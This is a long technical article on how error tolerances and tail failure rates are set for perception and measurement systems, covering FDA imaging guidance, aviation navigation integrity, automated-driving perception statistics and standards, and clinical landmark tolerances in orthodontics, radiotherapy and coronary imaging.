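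The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions*, covers software that reports measurements from medical images, such as a volume or a diameter. The FDA asks manufacturers to define what the software measures, assess its bias and precision under realistic conditions, and tell users how uncertain the results are. The guidance sets neither a maximum error for any particular measurement nor the share of cases that must meet one. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, and the FDA reviews them.

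The agency took the same approach to AI in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The agency asks manufacturers to test a system on data kept separate from its training data, report results with confidence intervals, and show how the system performs in relevant groups of patients. This information would help a reader judge a tail failure rate, but the draft does not require manufacturers to report one.

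This flexibility makes sense because imaging software measures hundreds of different things, and the harm from a 3 mm error depends on whether a surgeon is planning a cut or a radiologist is tracking slow growth. Glucose meters, by contrast, all measure the same quantity for much the same purpose, and a laboratory can check their readings. But the flexibility also makes results hard to compare. Two companies could sell software that measures the aorta, one tested against a tolerance of 2 mm and the other against 5 mm, and both could truthfully report that 95% of cases met their criterion.

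## Safety thresholds for perception in vehicles and aircraft

Aviation rules for satellite navigation set an error tolerance, a permitted failure rate and a time limit for warning the pilot. Standards for automated road vehicles mostly leave such numbers to the manufacturer, who must work out how often an error in a camera or other sensor would lead to a crash.

### Accuracy and integrity in satellite navigation

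The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, publishes requirements for several categories of runway approach. The table lists its figures for APV-I, a category in which satellite signals guide the aircraft sideways and vertically.

| Requirement for APV-I | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95th percentile error) | 16 m | 20 m |
| Alert limit | 40 m | 50 m |
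| Time to alert | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

The *alert limit* is the tolerance, the largest position error that is still safe. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning reaching the pilot in time. For APV-I, ICAO allows an integrity risk of 2 in 10 million per approach.

A system can meet the accuracy requirement and still be too dangerous. Suppose it is within 1 m of the true position on 999,999 approaches, but 200 m off without warning on one. Its 95th percentile error is at most 1 m, but its integrity risk is five times the limit. The accuracy figure is a poor guide even if errors are normally distributed. A system that just meets the 20 m vertical requirement would then be more than 50 m off about one time in a million at any given moment, which exceeds the integrity risk allowed for a whole approach.

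A receiver in flight cannot measure its own error, because it does not know the true position. It calculates a *protection level* instead, which Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, define as an upper bound on the error that holds with a specified probability even if a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the system declares itself unavailable and the crew use other instruments. There are four possible outcomes:

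| | Protection level below alert limit | Protection level above alert limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Error within alert limit** | Normal use | Unnecessary warning |
| **Error above alert limit** | Dangerous error without a warning | Dangerous error with a warning |

Only dangerous errors without a warning count towards the integrity risk. A tail failure rate that treats missing outputs as failures would count every outcome except normal use. Aviation accounts for the other outcomes separately through *availability*, the fraction of time the system can safely be used. Both figures are necessary because a receiver that always gave a warning would have zero integrity risk but could never be used.

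### Landing with a camera

Several research groups want to apply the same method to cameras that guide aircraft to the runway. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) gives two reasons for adding a camera. Controllers may have to keep areas near the runway clear to protect the radio signals of an instrument landing system, so fewer aircraft can land. Disturbances in the upper atmosphere make it harder to certify satellite-based landing for very poor visibility.

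Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, describe a neural network that marks points on the runway, such as its corners, and estimates how uncertain each one is. From these points, a program calculates the position and orientation of the aircraft. The group also adapted a check from satellite receivers that rejects faulty outputs. Bruvik and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, added the protection level. Their method works as follows:

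1. From the estimated position, the program calculates where the corners should appear in the image and measures the mismatch with the network's marks.
2. If the mismatch is above a threshold, it rejects the image.
3. For each corner, it finds the misplacement that would shift the position most while adding the least mismatch, and how large that misplacement could be without being likely to fail the check.
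4. It takes the worst of these shifts and adds an allowance for ordinary noise.

For each direction, the result is

$$\text{protection level} = g\lambda + k\sigma$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest mismatch from a fault that the check could still miss with the permitted probability, and $g$ is the most the position can move per unit of mismatch. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary error, and $k$ depends on the permitted risk. If ordinary error may account for half of a permitted risk of 2 in 10 million, $k$ is about 5.3.

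The check needs more measurements than unknowns. Four corners provide eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. That is enough to detect one misplaced corner but not two. A network that mistakes something else for the edge of the runway could misplace both corners on that edge. If all four corners shift to where they would appear from some other position, the mismatch is zero and no threshold can catch the error. Using more points on the runway would help, as would taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument.

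The network's fault rate is also unknown. Satellite navigation has historical records of faults, but Bruvik and colleagues had no equivalent for networks that locate runway corners. They assumed that each corner has the same probability $p$ of a fault and that faults are independent, and they treated the risk from combinations of faults too large for the check as negligible. With four corners, the chance of two or more faults is about $6p^2$. Keeping this below 2 in 10 million would require $p$ to be below about 1 in 5,500, even if the entire risk budget were allotted to these faults. Glare or a misread marking could affect several corners together, which would make multiple faults more likely than this estimate.

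Test data are a further weakness. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a runway image dataset, notes that studies of vision-only landing typically use private data or a single simulator and rarely describe in detail the conditions the system is meant for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for such a description in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. It also expects applicants to carry out a safety assessment and estimate how well the model's test performance will carry over to new data. The guidance sets no alert limit for cameras or permitted miss rate for neural networks.

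### From missed frames to hazards per hour

A car's sensors scan the road many times a second, and most individual mistakes have no consequences. To convert a perception error rate into a rate of dangerous events, an engineer needs to know how long errors last, how often the car is in a situation where they matter, and whether another sensor covers them. A simple version of the calculation is

$$\text{hazards per hour} = R \times p_S \times p_C$$

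where $R$ is the number of misses per hour that last long enough to matter, $p_S$ is the share of driving time in which such a miss would cause a crash, and $p_C$ is the probability that the other sensors miss the object too.

Suppose a camera takes 10 frames a second, an object is always in view, and the software misses it in one frame in 1,000. That makes 36 missed frames an hour. If the car can tolerate gaps of up to four frames, only runs of five or more missed frames matter. If misses are independent, the probability of missing five particular frames in a row is $0.001^5 = 10^{-15}$. If one miss guarantees that the other four frames are missed too, the probability is $10^{-3}$, a trillion times higher.

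*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes how to handle cases between these extremes. The rate of runs of at least five errors is the rate of runs of at least four, multiplied by the probability that a fifth error follows. The table applies this to the example, assuming that the probability of another miss is constant throughout a run.

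| Chance that the next frame is also missed | Average length of a run | Chance that five given frames are all missed | Runs of five or more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 frame | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000000000036 |
| 10% | 1.1 frames | $10^{-7}$ | 0.003 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.00006 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 0.0007 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 100 frames | 0.001 | 0.35 |

All five systems miss 36 frames an hour. At 99%, long runs are rarer than at 90%, but they last ten seconds on average. The miss rate per frame is therefore almost useless as a safety figure unless the tester also reports how long the misses last. Misses tend to cluster because a low sun or a poorly reflecting object affects many frames in a row. Berk and colleagues point out that a single measurement error seldom causes unsafe behaviour, since driver assistance systems react only to information that is consistent over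 several measurements.

The 50% row has 1.1 long misses an hour. If the car is in a dangerous situation 1% of the time, and the other sensors miss the object in 1% of these cases, the result is one hazard in about 9,000 hours. These percentages are only illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the events are independent, but heavy rain could make all of them more likely at once.

Weather also affects the average. If a sensor makes one serious error per 1,000 hours in ordinary weather and 100 in snow, and 5% of driving is in snow, about 84% of its serious errors happen in snow. Berk and colleagues therefore recommend dividing test time between weather conditions in the proportions drivers will meet.

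### A model of perception errors and crashes

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses real traffic data for part of this calculation. The researchers worked at Intel and Mobileye, which makes driver assistance and self-driving systems. MTBF stands for *mean time between failures*, where a failure is a collision. The model distinguishes errors that make a situation look more dangerous than it is, such as detecting an obstacle that isn't there, from errors that make it look safer, such as missing a car. For each type of error and range of speeds, it multiplies the error rate by the probability of being in a situation where that error would cause a collision.

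The team applied the model to missed vehicles on German motorways, using 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. They counted a situation as potentially dangerous if the car in front was braking or the following car was less than five seconds from hitting it.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
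| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The dangerous share is 19.9% when weighted by driving time. Human drivers on these roads have a crash with severe or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours. To go a million hours between such crashes, a car could have at most one severe miss about every 200,000 hours.

The researchers also ran the calculation in the other direction, estimating a crash rate from the misses of an academic detector that used lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The detector had three severe misses, totaling 17 frames, in 1.4 hours of recordings. The model predicted a severe crash about every 25 minutes. Oboril and colleagues expected a commercial system with several kinds of sensor to do much better, and presented the result only to show how the model works.

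The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one error. The model treats each of the 17 frames as a separate miss, and counting them as three misses would extend the estimated time between crashes to more than two hours. The team acknowledged that their model gives the same rate for one miss lasting 500 frames and 100 misses lasting five frames each, and planned to include duration in later work. They also combined non-motorway perception data with motorway traffic, and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. The formula shows which quantities a manufacturer has to measure, but these results are too rough to serve as a safety target.

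### When several sensors miss the same object

Berk and colleagues calculated how much protection extra sensors give. In their example, a car has three identical sensors, each of which makes one dangerous error per 10 million hours, and perception fails when at least two are wrong in the same measurement. A measurement takes 0.05 seconds, so the probability $p$ that a given sensor makes a dangerous error in a given measurement is about $1.4\times10^{-12}$.

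If the sensors fail independently, two or more are wrong with probability of about $3p^2$, which gives $4.2\times10^{-19}$ failures per hour. If each of the other sensors has even a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong when one is wrong, the failure rate rises to about $3\times10^{-12}$ per hour, roughly seven million times higher, because 1 in 100,000 is still far greater than $p$. If the sensors always fail together, the extra two do not reduce the failure rate.

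The majority vote is a simplification, and the researchers thought real methods for combining sensors would probably do better. Their warning against assuming that sensors fail independently also applies to those methods, because fog can hide a pedestrian from a camera and a lidar at once.

### Why one distance tolerance is not enough

The same error in metres can be harmless in one traffic scene and fatal in another. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake to avoid an object ahead. If the object moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

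$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(d - v\,t)}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $v$ is the speed at which the gap is closing, and $t$ is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The table uses this formula for a system that places every object 2 m too far away.

| Reported distance | True distance | Closing speed | Braking that seems sufficient | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 98 m | 10 m/s | 0.52 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |
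| 30 m | 28 m | 10 m/s | 1.9 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 8 m | 10 m/s | 7.1 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 8 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

Emergency braking reaches a deceleration of about 10 m/s². The error therefore makes almost no difference at 100 m but uses up all the remaining braking capacity at 10 m. The error has no immediate effect if the gap is not closing. A tolerance of 2 m would give all four cases the same result.

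The direction of the error also matters. An object reported too close may cause unnecessary braking, while one reported too far away may cause late braking. With a sideways error of 1 m, a system can report that a pedestrian in the road is on the pavement. One solution is to set the tolerance by the consequence of the error instead of its size in metres.

### Scoring errors by the braking or steering they demand

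Kaul and colleagues propose three measures of this kind. The first, for missed objects, is the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment while it was missed. The second, for phantom objects, is the total speed the car would lose by braking for the phantom over its lifetime. The third, for both types of error, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

The study tested three perception systems on two public driving datasets. It counted errors by *track*, which follows one object through successive frames, so a car missed for 38 frames counted once. On one of the datasets, nuScenes, 70–84% of the missed tracks were safe by the braking measure, meaning they required braking of less than 2 m/s². Of the phantom tracks, 76–93% were safe by the lost-speed measure, and 98–99% of all tracks were safe by the steering measure.

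For each system, several hundred missed tracks were in the most severe braking category, above 6 m/s². The researchers describe these counts as upper bounds because their test for a possible collision ignores lanes and road boundaries. Across the three systems, 2,379 of 10,671 missed cars (22%) required hard braking, at least 4 m/s². About 90% of these were not in the vehicle's path, and excluding them would lower the share to roughly 2%.

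A stricter collision test reduced the number of missed cars and trucks placed in the two most severe categories from 2,946 to 47. This test assumes that each vehicle follows a single predicted path, so it could overlook a collision caused by someone changing course. Neither number is a reliable count of dangerous misses. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors that deserve a closer look, but not for certifying a vehicle.

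The measures can still show differences that a simple count misses. On nuScenes, the CenterPoint system produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more lost speed in total. On the other dataset, Argoverse 2, the ranking by lost speed was reversed. A third system, BEVFusion, produced less than a tenth as many phantom cars as either on nuScenes, but missed more real ones. A manufacturer should therefore report missed and phantom objects separately, with a limit for each.

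### A single score for objects and lanes

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a score that combines errors in detecting objects with errors in detecting lanes. The score runs from 0 for a high risk of death to 1 for safe perception. For each object, the method multiplies how urgently the car needs to see it by how severe a collision would be. The worst object counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one and the second worst four times as much, so correct detections elsewhere cannot easily offset one dangerous miss. The method also adjusts the score when the two kinds of error interact, for example when a missed vehicle is inside a wrongly detected lane.

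The researchers tested the safety score on 4,995 frames from 159 scenarios that end in a collision. The standard F1 score, which combines the share of real objects found with the share of detections that are correct, averaged 0.974. The combined safety score averaged 0.552, with a minimum of 0.012. In one scenario, the software failed to detect a car approaching from the left. As the car got closer, the object part of the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

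Part of the gap between 0.974 and 0.552 comes from the lanes, which the F1 figure for objects does not cover. The safety score for objects alone averaged 0.697. The test used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors and included only scenarios with a crash, so it does not show how often dangerous misses happen in ordinary driving.

Because 0.552 is a mean, it does not show how many frames were dangerous. Gamerdinger and colleagues define their lowest category, from 0 to 0.2, as a high risk of death, so the share of frames in that category would be a tail failure rate.

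### How far ahead detection is reliable

Detection usually gets worse with distance. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, a paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, propose reporting the farthest distance at which a system still detects an object reliably. In each frame, they multiply the software's confidence by how well its box or outline overlaps the real object. If $Y_x$ is this quality score at distance $x$, then

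$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(Y_x > y) > p\}$$

where the user chooses the minimum quality $y$ and the required pass rate $p$. In the terms used for medical devices, a frame fails if its quality is not above $y$, and the permitted failure rate is $1-p$. The measure thus fixes the failure rate and reports the distance at which the system reaches it.

A driver or a planning system needs a certain distance to stop the car. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², that distance is about 19 m at 50 km/h and about 100 m at 130 km/h. A perception system that is reliable up to 80 m might therefore be good enough in a town but not on a motorway.

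The researchers recorded 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test road in Virginia, at distances from 4 m to 250 m, in clear weather and artificial rain. One detector's reliable distance for the car was much shorter in daytime rain than in clear daylight. They also show why a single confidence cut-off can be misleading. On a motorway, another detector's confidence for the car ahead was at least 0.90 at close range but fluctuated beyond 70 m, dropping as low as 0.24. With a cut-off of 0.4, the detector would repeatedly lose the car and detect it again.

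The published example for the red car sets $p$ to 0.5, which allows almost half the frames at that distance to fail. A safety test would need a much stricter value and would have to check for long runs of failures. The formula also takes the greatest distance that meets the condition, even if detection is unreliable at some shorter distance. If a system passed up to 50 m, failed from 50 to 70 m and passed again at 90 m, the result would be at least 90 m. A safer definition would stop at the shortest distance that fails the condition. Jiang and colleagues average the distance over many values of $y$ and $p$ to compare systems, but a manufacturer needs the result at the one pair of values that its vehicle requires.

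### What the rules for automated driving require

The main standards set out how manufacturers should justify their safety targets, but do not set numerical targets for perception. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It requires the manufacturer to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, define how much remaining risk is acceptable, and show by analysis and testing that the vehicle stays within that limit. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires the manufacturer to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, show that the training and test data are suitable, and monitor the system in use.

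| Document | Numerical requirement or general standard | Permitted perception error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The manufacturer derives requirements for the AI | None |
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | A forward detection range of at least 46 m for systems limited to 60 km/h | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | An indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation | None |
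| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers | None |

UN Regulation 157 comes closest to setting a perception tolerance. It specifies how far ahead the system must be able to detect other road users, but does not specify what share of them it may miss within that range. A broader draft UN regulation on automated driving relies on a documented safety case from the manufacturer, plus audits, tests and monitoring on the road. In the United States, the federal road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes, which provides evidence about failures only after they happen.

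The EU figure applies to the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer has to divide it among perception, planning, brakes and everything else. If the manufacturer allotted all of it to missed vehicles on a German motorway, and each resulting crash killed one person, the car could have at most one severe miss in about two million hours, using the dangerous share of 19.9% from Oboril and colleagues. The limit would be different on another road or with another definition of a severe miss.

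As with medical imaging software, this flexibility allows different uses but makes products hard to compare. A delivery robot moving at walking pace, for example, does not need the same perception as a lorry on a motorway.

### What Intel and Mobileye propose

The two companies have argued for a standard based on the time between perception failures. Weast, an executive at both companies, sets out this position in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), arguing that a missed object should count as a failure only if it stops the car from following a safety model, a set of rules for keeping safe distances and responding to danger. Missing an object 50 m off the side of the road would not count.

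Weast suggests a target of 10 million hours between failures but considers it infeasible to prove this by driving. Weast instead proposes building two separate perception systems, one with cameras and the other with radar and lidar, and showing that each goes 10,000 hours between failures. If the systems are independent, Weast calculates, they would fail together once in 100 million hours.

On its website, Mobileye similarly asks regulators to define a failure and set an acceptable mean time between failures, starting from roughly the level of human drivers. It also multiplies the probabilities that its separate systems miss an object. But it defines a perception error more narrowly than Weast does, counting only an error that "inevitably leads to a crash".

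The weakest part of the argument is multiplying the sensors' failure rates, which assumes that the sensors fail independently. If the camera fails once in 10,000 hours and one in 1,000 of those failures coincides with a failure of the radar and lidar, the combined system fails once in 10 million hours, which only just meets the target. If one in 100 does, the system fails once in a million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. Berk and colleagues had already warned that engineers would have to demonstrate low dependence between sensors, probably with additional testing. Observing 1,000 camera failures would take 10 million hours of driving, the amount Weast wanted to avoid. Simulation and deliberate tests in fog or glare could reduce the driving needed, but the manufacturer would then have to show that they represent real conditions.

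The result also depends on how long failures last. Multiplying two hourly rates gives the chance that both systems fail within the same hour, but not necessarily at the same moment. Independent failures of one second would overlap much less often than once in 100 million hours. Failures that each lasted for a two-hour journey, perhaps because of mud on a lens, would overlap about once in 25 million hours.

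Weast also treats phantom objects mainly as a matter of comfort, since unnecessary braking should not cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. Some drivers follow too closely, however, and Oboril and colleagues calculated that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h could cause a severe collision if the car behind was less than 20 m away. They considered this risk much less important than missed vehicles on the motorways they studied, but it is a reason to measure phantom braking rather than exclude it by definition.

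Under Mobileye's definition, if the software misses a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, the miss does not count because no crash was inevitable, so other people's quick reactions can improve the system's record. Weast's criterion is better in this respect because it would count the miss if the car should have braked.

The human benchmark varies as well. Mobileye puts human drivers at about 500,000 miles between failures, or some 17,000 hours at 30 miles per hour. Weast uses 50,000 hours between crashes with injuries, and the motorway study uses about 130,000 hours between crashes with severe or fatal injuries. Weast describes 100 million hours as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it is only 2,000 times the paper's own benchmark. A regulator would have to specify the roads, the crash severity and the rule for counting a miss before using mean time between failures to compare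 two vehicles.

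## Setting a tolerance where no standard exists

Most imaging and perception tasks have no official limit like the one for glucose monitors, so developers often copy a cut-off from earlier papers. This lets readers compare results, but it doesn't show that errors beyond the cut-off do any harm.

### Cut-offs in computer vision

A stereo camera estimates distance from *disparity*, the number of pixels by which an object shifts between the left and right images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Scharstein and Szeliski (2002) laid the basis for the Middlebury stereo benchmark in *A Taxonomy and Evaluation of Dense Two-Frame Stereo Correspondence Algorithms*. They counted a pixel as bad if its disparity was off by more than 1 pixel, a threshold they chose to match earlier studies. A later version of the benchmark reports the share of bad pixels at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 pixels.

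The 2015 version of KITTI, a benchmark recorded from a car, counts a pixel as wrong only if its disparity error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. KITTI's cameras are about 0.54 m apart and have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so the distance in metres is roughly 389 divided by the disparity in pixels. The table shows what the rule allows when the software underestimates the disparity.

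| True disparity | True distance | Largest error allowed | Distance reported with that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 3.9 m | 5 pixels | 4.1 m |
| 60 pixels | 6.5 m | 3 pixels | 6.8 m |
| 20 pixels | 19.4 m | 3 pixels | 22.9 m |
| 10 pixels | 38.9 m | 3 pixels | 55.5 m |

A disparity error of 3 pixels changes the estimated distance by about 0.3 m for the object at 6.5 m but by almost 17 m for the one at 38.9 m. A limit in pixels is reasonable for comparing matching algorithms, which produce disparities. A car manufacturer needs a limit based on distance or on the braking that the error would cause.

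The benchmark is also scored by pixel rather than by object. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, standing 20 m away, covers about 1,100 pixels, or 0.24% of a KITTI image. Missing the pedestrian completely would barely change the software's score.

Software that finds facial landmarks usually has a relative error limit. Developers average the error over all the landmarks in an image, divide it by the distance between the eyes, and often count the image as a failure if the result is above 0.08 or 0.10. In *NeoLoc-68*, Bin-Obaid, Cobo and colleagues (2026) applied the 0.08 limit to newborns in hospital. Their software places 68 landmarks on a baby's face and could eventually help to assess pain from facial expressions.

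After training on images from the hospital, the software failed on 124 of the 556 faces it detected (22.3%). It missed the face entirely in 10 of the 566 test images (1.77%), which the researchers reported separately. Counting missed faces as failures gives a tail failure rate of 23.7%.

The choice between 0.08 and 0.10 matters here. Bin-Obaid and colleagues also reported the average pass rate over all limits from zero to 0.08 (29.24%) and from zero to 0.10 (40.25%). The average pass rate between the two limits is therefore

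$$\frac{0.10\times0.4025-0.08\times0.2924}{0.10-0.08}=0.843$$

On average, 15.7% of detected faces fail at limits in this range. The failure rate cannot increase as the limit rises, so it is at most 15.7% at 0.10, compared with 22.3% at 0.08.

Neither limit is closely related to pain. Ten of the 68 landmarks are on the eyebrows, and a bulging brow is one of the signs of pain that nurses look for. If all ten were wrong by half the distance between the eyes and the other 58 were perfect, the average error would be $10\times0.5/68=0.074$ of that distance, and the image would pass.

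### The 2 mm limit for skull landmarks

*Tracing Like a Clinician* calls 2 mm the "clinical threshold" for landmarks on skull X-rays, and the 2023 competition used the same limit. That limit goes back at least to the early years of automated landmarking. In *An evaluation of active shape models for the automatic identification of cephalometric landmarks*, Hutton, Cunningham and Hammond (2000) reported that their software placed 13% of landmarks within 1 mm, 35% within 2 mm and 74% within 5 mm.

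A 2014 competition helped make 2 mm the main tolerance. *Evaluation and Comparison of Anatomical Landmark Detection Methods for Cephalometric X-Ray Images*, by the organisers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2015), reports success rates at 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 mm and calls 2 mm the acceptable range in clinical practice. Later papers have followed it, which makes results from different years easier to compare.

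This history shows that 2 mm is a custom among researchers and orthodontists, not evidence that treatment goes wrong when a landmark is 2.1 mm off. *Cephalometric landmarks identification and reproducibility* (Trpkova, Major and colleagues, 1997) combined studies of human error and recommended 0.59 mm horizontally and 0.56 mm vertically as acceptable levels of error. Those figures describe the total error over repeated readings, so they are not directly comparable with a limit for a single landmark, but they show that 2 mm is not the only defensible choice.

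### Working back from the consequence

The best reason for a tolerance is that a larger error would change the patient's care, such as the diagnosis, the radiation dose or the route of a needle. The tolerance for the stroke software described earlier comes from how far off the starting position can be before the alignment fails.

Orthodontists calculate angles from landmarks on the skull. One of these angles, ANB, compares the positions of the upper and lower jaws. Its corner is the nasion, at the bridge of the nose, and its sides run to the A-point on the upper jaw and the B-point on the lower jaw. Under one common convention, an angle between 1° and 4° is Class I, a larger angle is Class II (lower jaw set back), and a smaller angle is Class III (lower jaw forward).

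Suppose the A-point is 60 mm from the nasion and the B-point is 100 mm away. If each is off by $t$ mm at right angles to its line, in opposite directions, the angle changes by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{t}{60}+\frac{t}{100}\ \text{radians}$$

With $t=2$ mm, this is 3.1°. An error of that size could move a patient from Class III across all of Class I and into Class II, even though both landmarks meet the 2 mm limit. Keeping the angular error within 2° would require each landmark to be within 1.3 mm in the worst direction. Keeping it within 1° would require 0.65 mm, which is less than the 0.9 to 1.4 mm by which human observers vary. An error along the line from the nasion does not change the angle.

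Limiting the error in the angle isn't enough, because an error within the limit can still change a patient's class. *Tracing Like a Clinician*, whose first author founded the company that makes the software, reports a mean ANB error of 0.94° in 151 patients and compares it with an accepted difference of 2° between examiners. But 72 of those patients (48%) were within 2° of the boundary between Classes I and II, so an error inside the accepted range could move them across it. Some of the same patients were also among the 34 within 2° of the boundary between Classes I and III.

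The software never confused Class II with Class III, so all its mistakes were between neighbouring classes. However, a few patients must have had errors much larger than the mean of 0.94°, because the errors had a standard deviation of 2.56°. If they were normally distributed, their average size would be about 2.0°.

Another option is to count a case as a failure whenever the class changes, but this would count a shift from 3.9° to 4.1° as a failure, even if the treatment stayed the same, and would miss a shift from 8° to 14°. It would be more useful to have orthodontists plan treatment from both sets of landmarks and count the plans that differ in an important way, though this takes far more work than measuring distances.

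In radiotherapy, the consequence of an outlining error depends on the safety margin that doctors add around the tumour. In *BAT-RM*, Ahmed, Sanjid and colleagues (2026) used a surface tolerance of 1 mm to test software that outlines cervical tumours and nearby organs. When they left out one part of the training method, the share of the tumour's surface within this tolerance fell from 97.8% to 95.5%. They considered the difference clinically meaningful because margins are typically 5 mm or less.

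That explanation doesn't show that 1 mm is the right limit. The extra 2.3% of the surface could be off by 1.1 mm, which a 5 mm margin would easily cover, or by 6 mm, which it would not. The researchers also resampled the scans to slices 2.5 mm apart, so an outline that begins one slice too high is off by more than the tolerance at the top of the organ.

A physicist could instead calculate how much of the margin is left for outlining errors. Suppose the margin is 5 mm and patient movement alone requires 4 mm. If the two errors are independent and combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, the outline can be off by up to $\sqrt{5^2-4^2}=3$ mm. This estimate is rough because an outlining error repeats at every treatment session, while movement changes from day to day.

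### Using the differences between readers

Developers often don't know how an error affects the patient, but they can usually ask several people to read the same image. If two careful readers differ by 2 mm, a 1.5 mm difference between the software and one of them is weak evidence of a mistake.

Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2021) used this approach for 21 organs in *Clinically Applicable Segmentation of Head and Neck Anatomy for Radiotherapy*. They had several people outline the same organs and measured the distances between the outlines. They set the tolerance for each organ at the 95th percentile of these distances. The tolerance was about 1 mm for the lower jaw, which has a clear edge on a CT scan, and almost 3 mm for the spinal cord.

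These limits are fairer than a single figure for all organs. Their main weakness is that they are based on readers' disagreement, which measures how hard the task is and may be unrelated to how much error a patient can tolerate. For example, the spinal cord has one of the loosest limits because its edge is hard to see, even though too much radiation to it can paralyse a patient.

The tolerance also depends on the readers. Poorly trained readers disagree more, which loosens the tolerance and makes the software look better. Readers who have all learned the same mistake agree closely, which tightens the tolerance.

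Reader variability is still useful for checking whether a tolerance can be tested. If the consequences of an error call for a tolerance of 0.65 mm and single readings vary by 1 mm, a test against one reader can't reliably show whether the software passes. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the random error to a third of that in a single reading, but it doesn't remove a mistake that all nine readers share.

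### Using the size of the structure

If a point has to land inside a structure, the structure's radius is a natural tolerance. A needle aimed at the centre of a round nodule 10 mm wide misses if it is more than 5 mm off. But the average radius is too loose a limit for patients with smaller structures. If the radius averages 5 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, an error of 4.9 mm would miss the structure in almost half of patients. A limit of 3 mm, two standard deviations below the average, would keep the point inside in about 98% of patients if the radii are normally distributed.

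This method works only if what matters is whether the point lands inside the structure. A point well inside a large organ can still be useless for measuring it, and a point just outside a blood vessel might be good enough for software that searches nearby for the vessel.

### Asking experts what is acceptable

Experts can also judge the results directly, as endocrinologists did for the glucose meter error grid. For an imaging system, doctors would review a sample of outputs with errors of many sizes and mark each one usable or unusable, without seeing the measured error. The developer could then set the tolerance at the error size where doctors commonly start marking outputs unusable.

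Experts will not all agree on how much error is acceptable. Suppose one doctor rejects 8 outlines out of 100, and another rejects the same 8 and 12 more. The failure rate is 8% if an outline fails only when both doctors reject it, and 20% if one rejection is enough. The developer has to choose the rule before collecting the judgements.

People also tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen. *Beyond Segmentation*, a study of coronary artery openings, provides some evidence of this. In the first 500 scans, three people marked each opening independently, and the most consistent annotator was typically 1.0 to 1.2 mm away from the average of the other two. For the next 500 scans, a program proposed the points, and the same annotator reviewed them and adjusted only 88 scans, by 1 mm or less. The program also missed an opening in 10 scans. If the annotator had marked all the openings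 without seeing the proposals, many of the marks would probably have been farther from the program's points. Experts who judge a finished output may therefore accept errors that they wouldn't make themselves.

The same problem affects studies of doctors who edit the software's output. Ahmed and colleagues found that junior oncologists using the software outlined a case in 29 minutes instead of 152, and that their outlines overlapped more with the reference. But doctors who start from the same outline are likely to agree more with one another whether or not it is right, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the software's errors were acceptable.

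### Four grades for the coronary arteries

The left and right coronary arteries leave the aorta through small openings called ostia. Software that traces the arteries often starts at these points, and surgeons need to locate them before some heart operations. Earlier studies counted a marked point as a failure if it was more than 2, 3.5 or 5 mm from the reference. *Beyond Segmentation* notes that these limits came "without a stated rationale", and proposes three limits with reasons.

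| Limit | Right ostium | Left ostium | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 1.08 mm | 1.45 mm | The radius of an unusually small opening |
| Inter-reader | 1.85 mm | 2.59 mm | The distance within which 75% of human readings fell |
| Failure | 5 mm | 5 mm | The largest limit in earlier studies |

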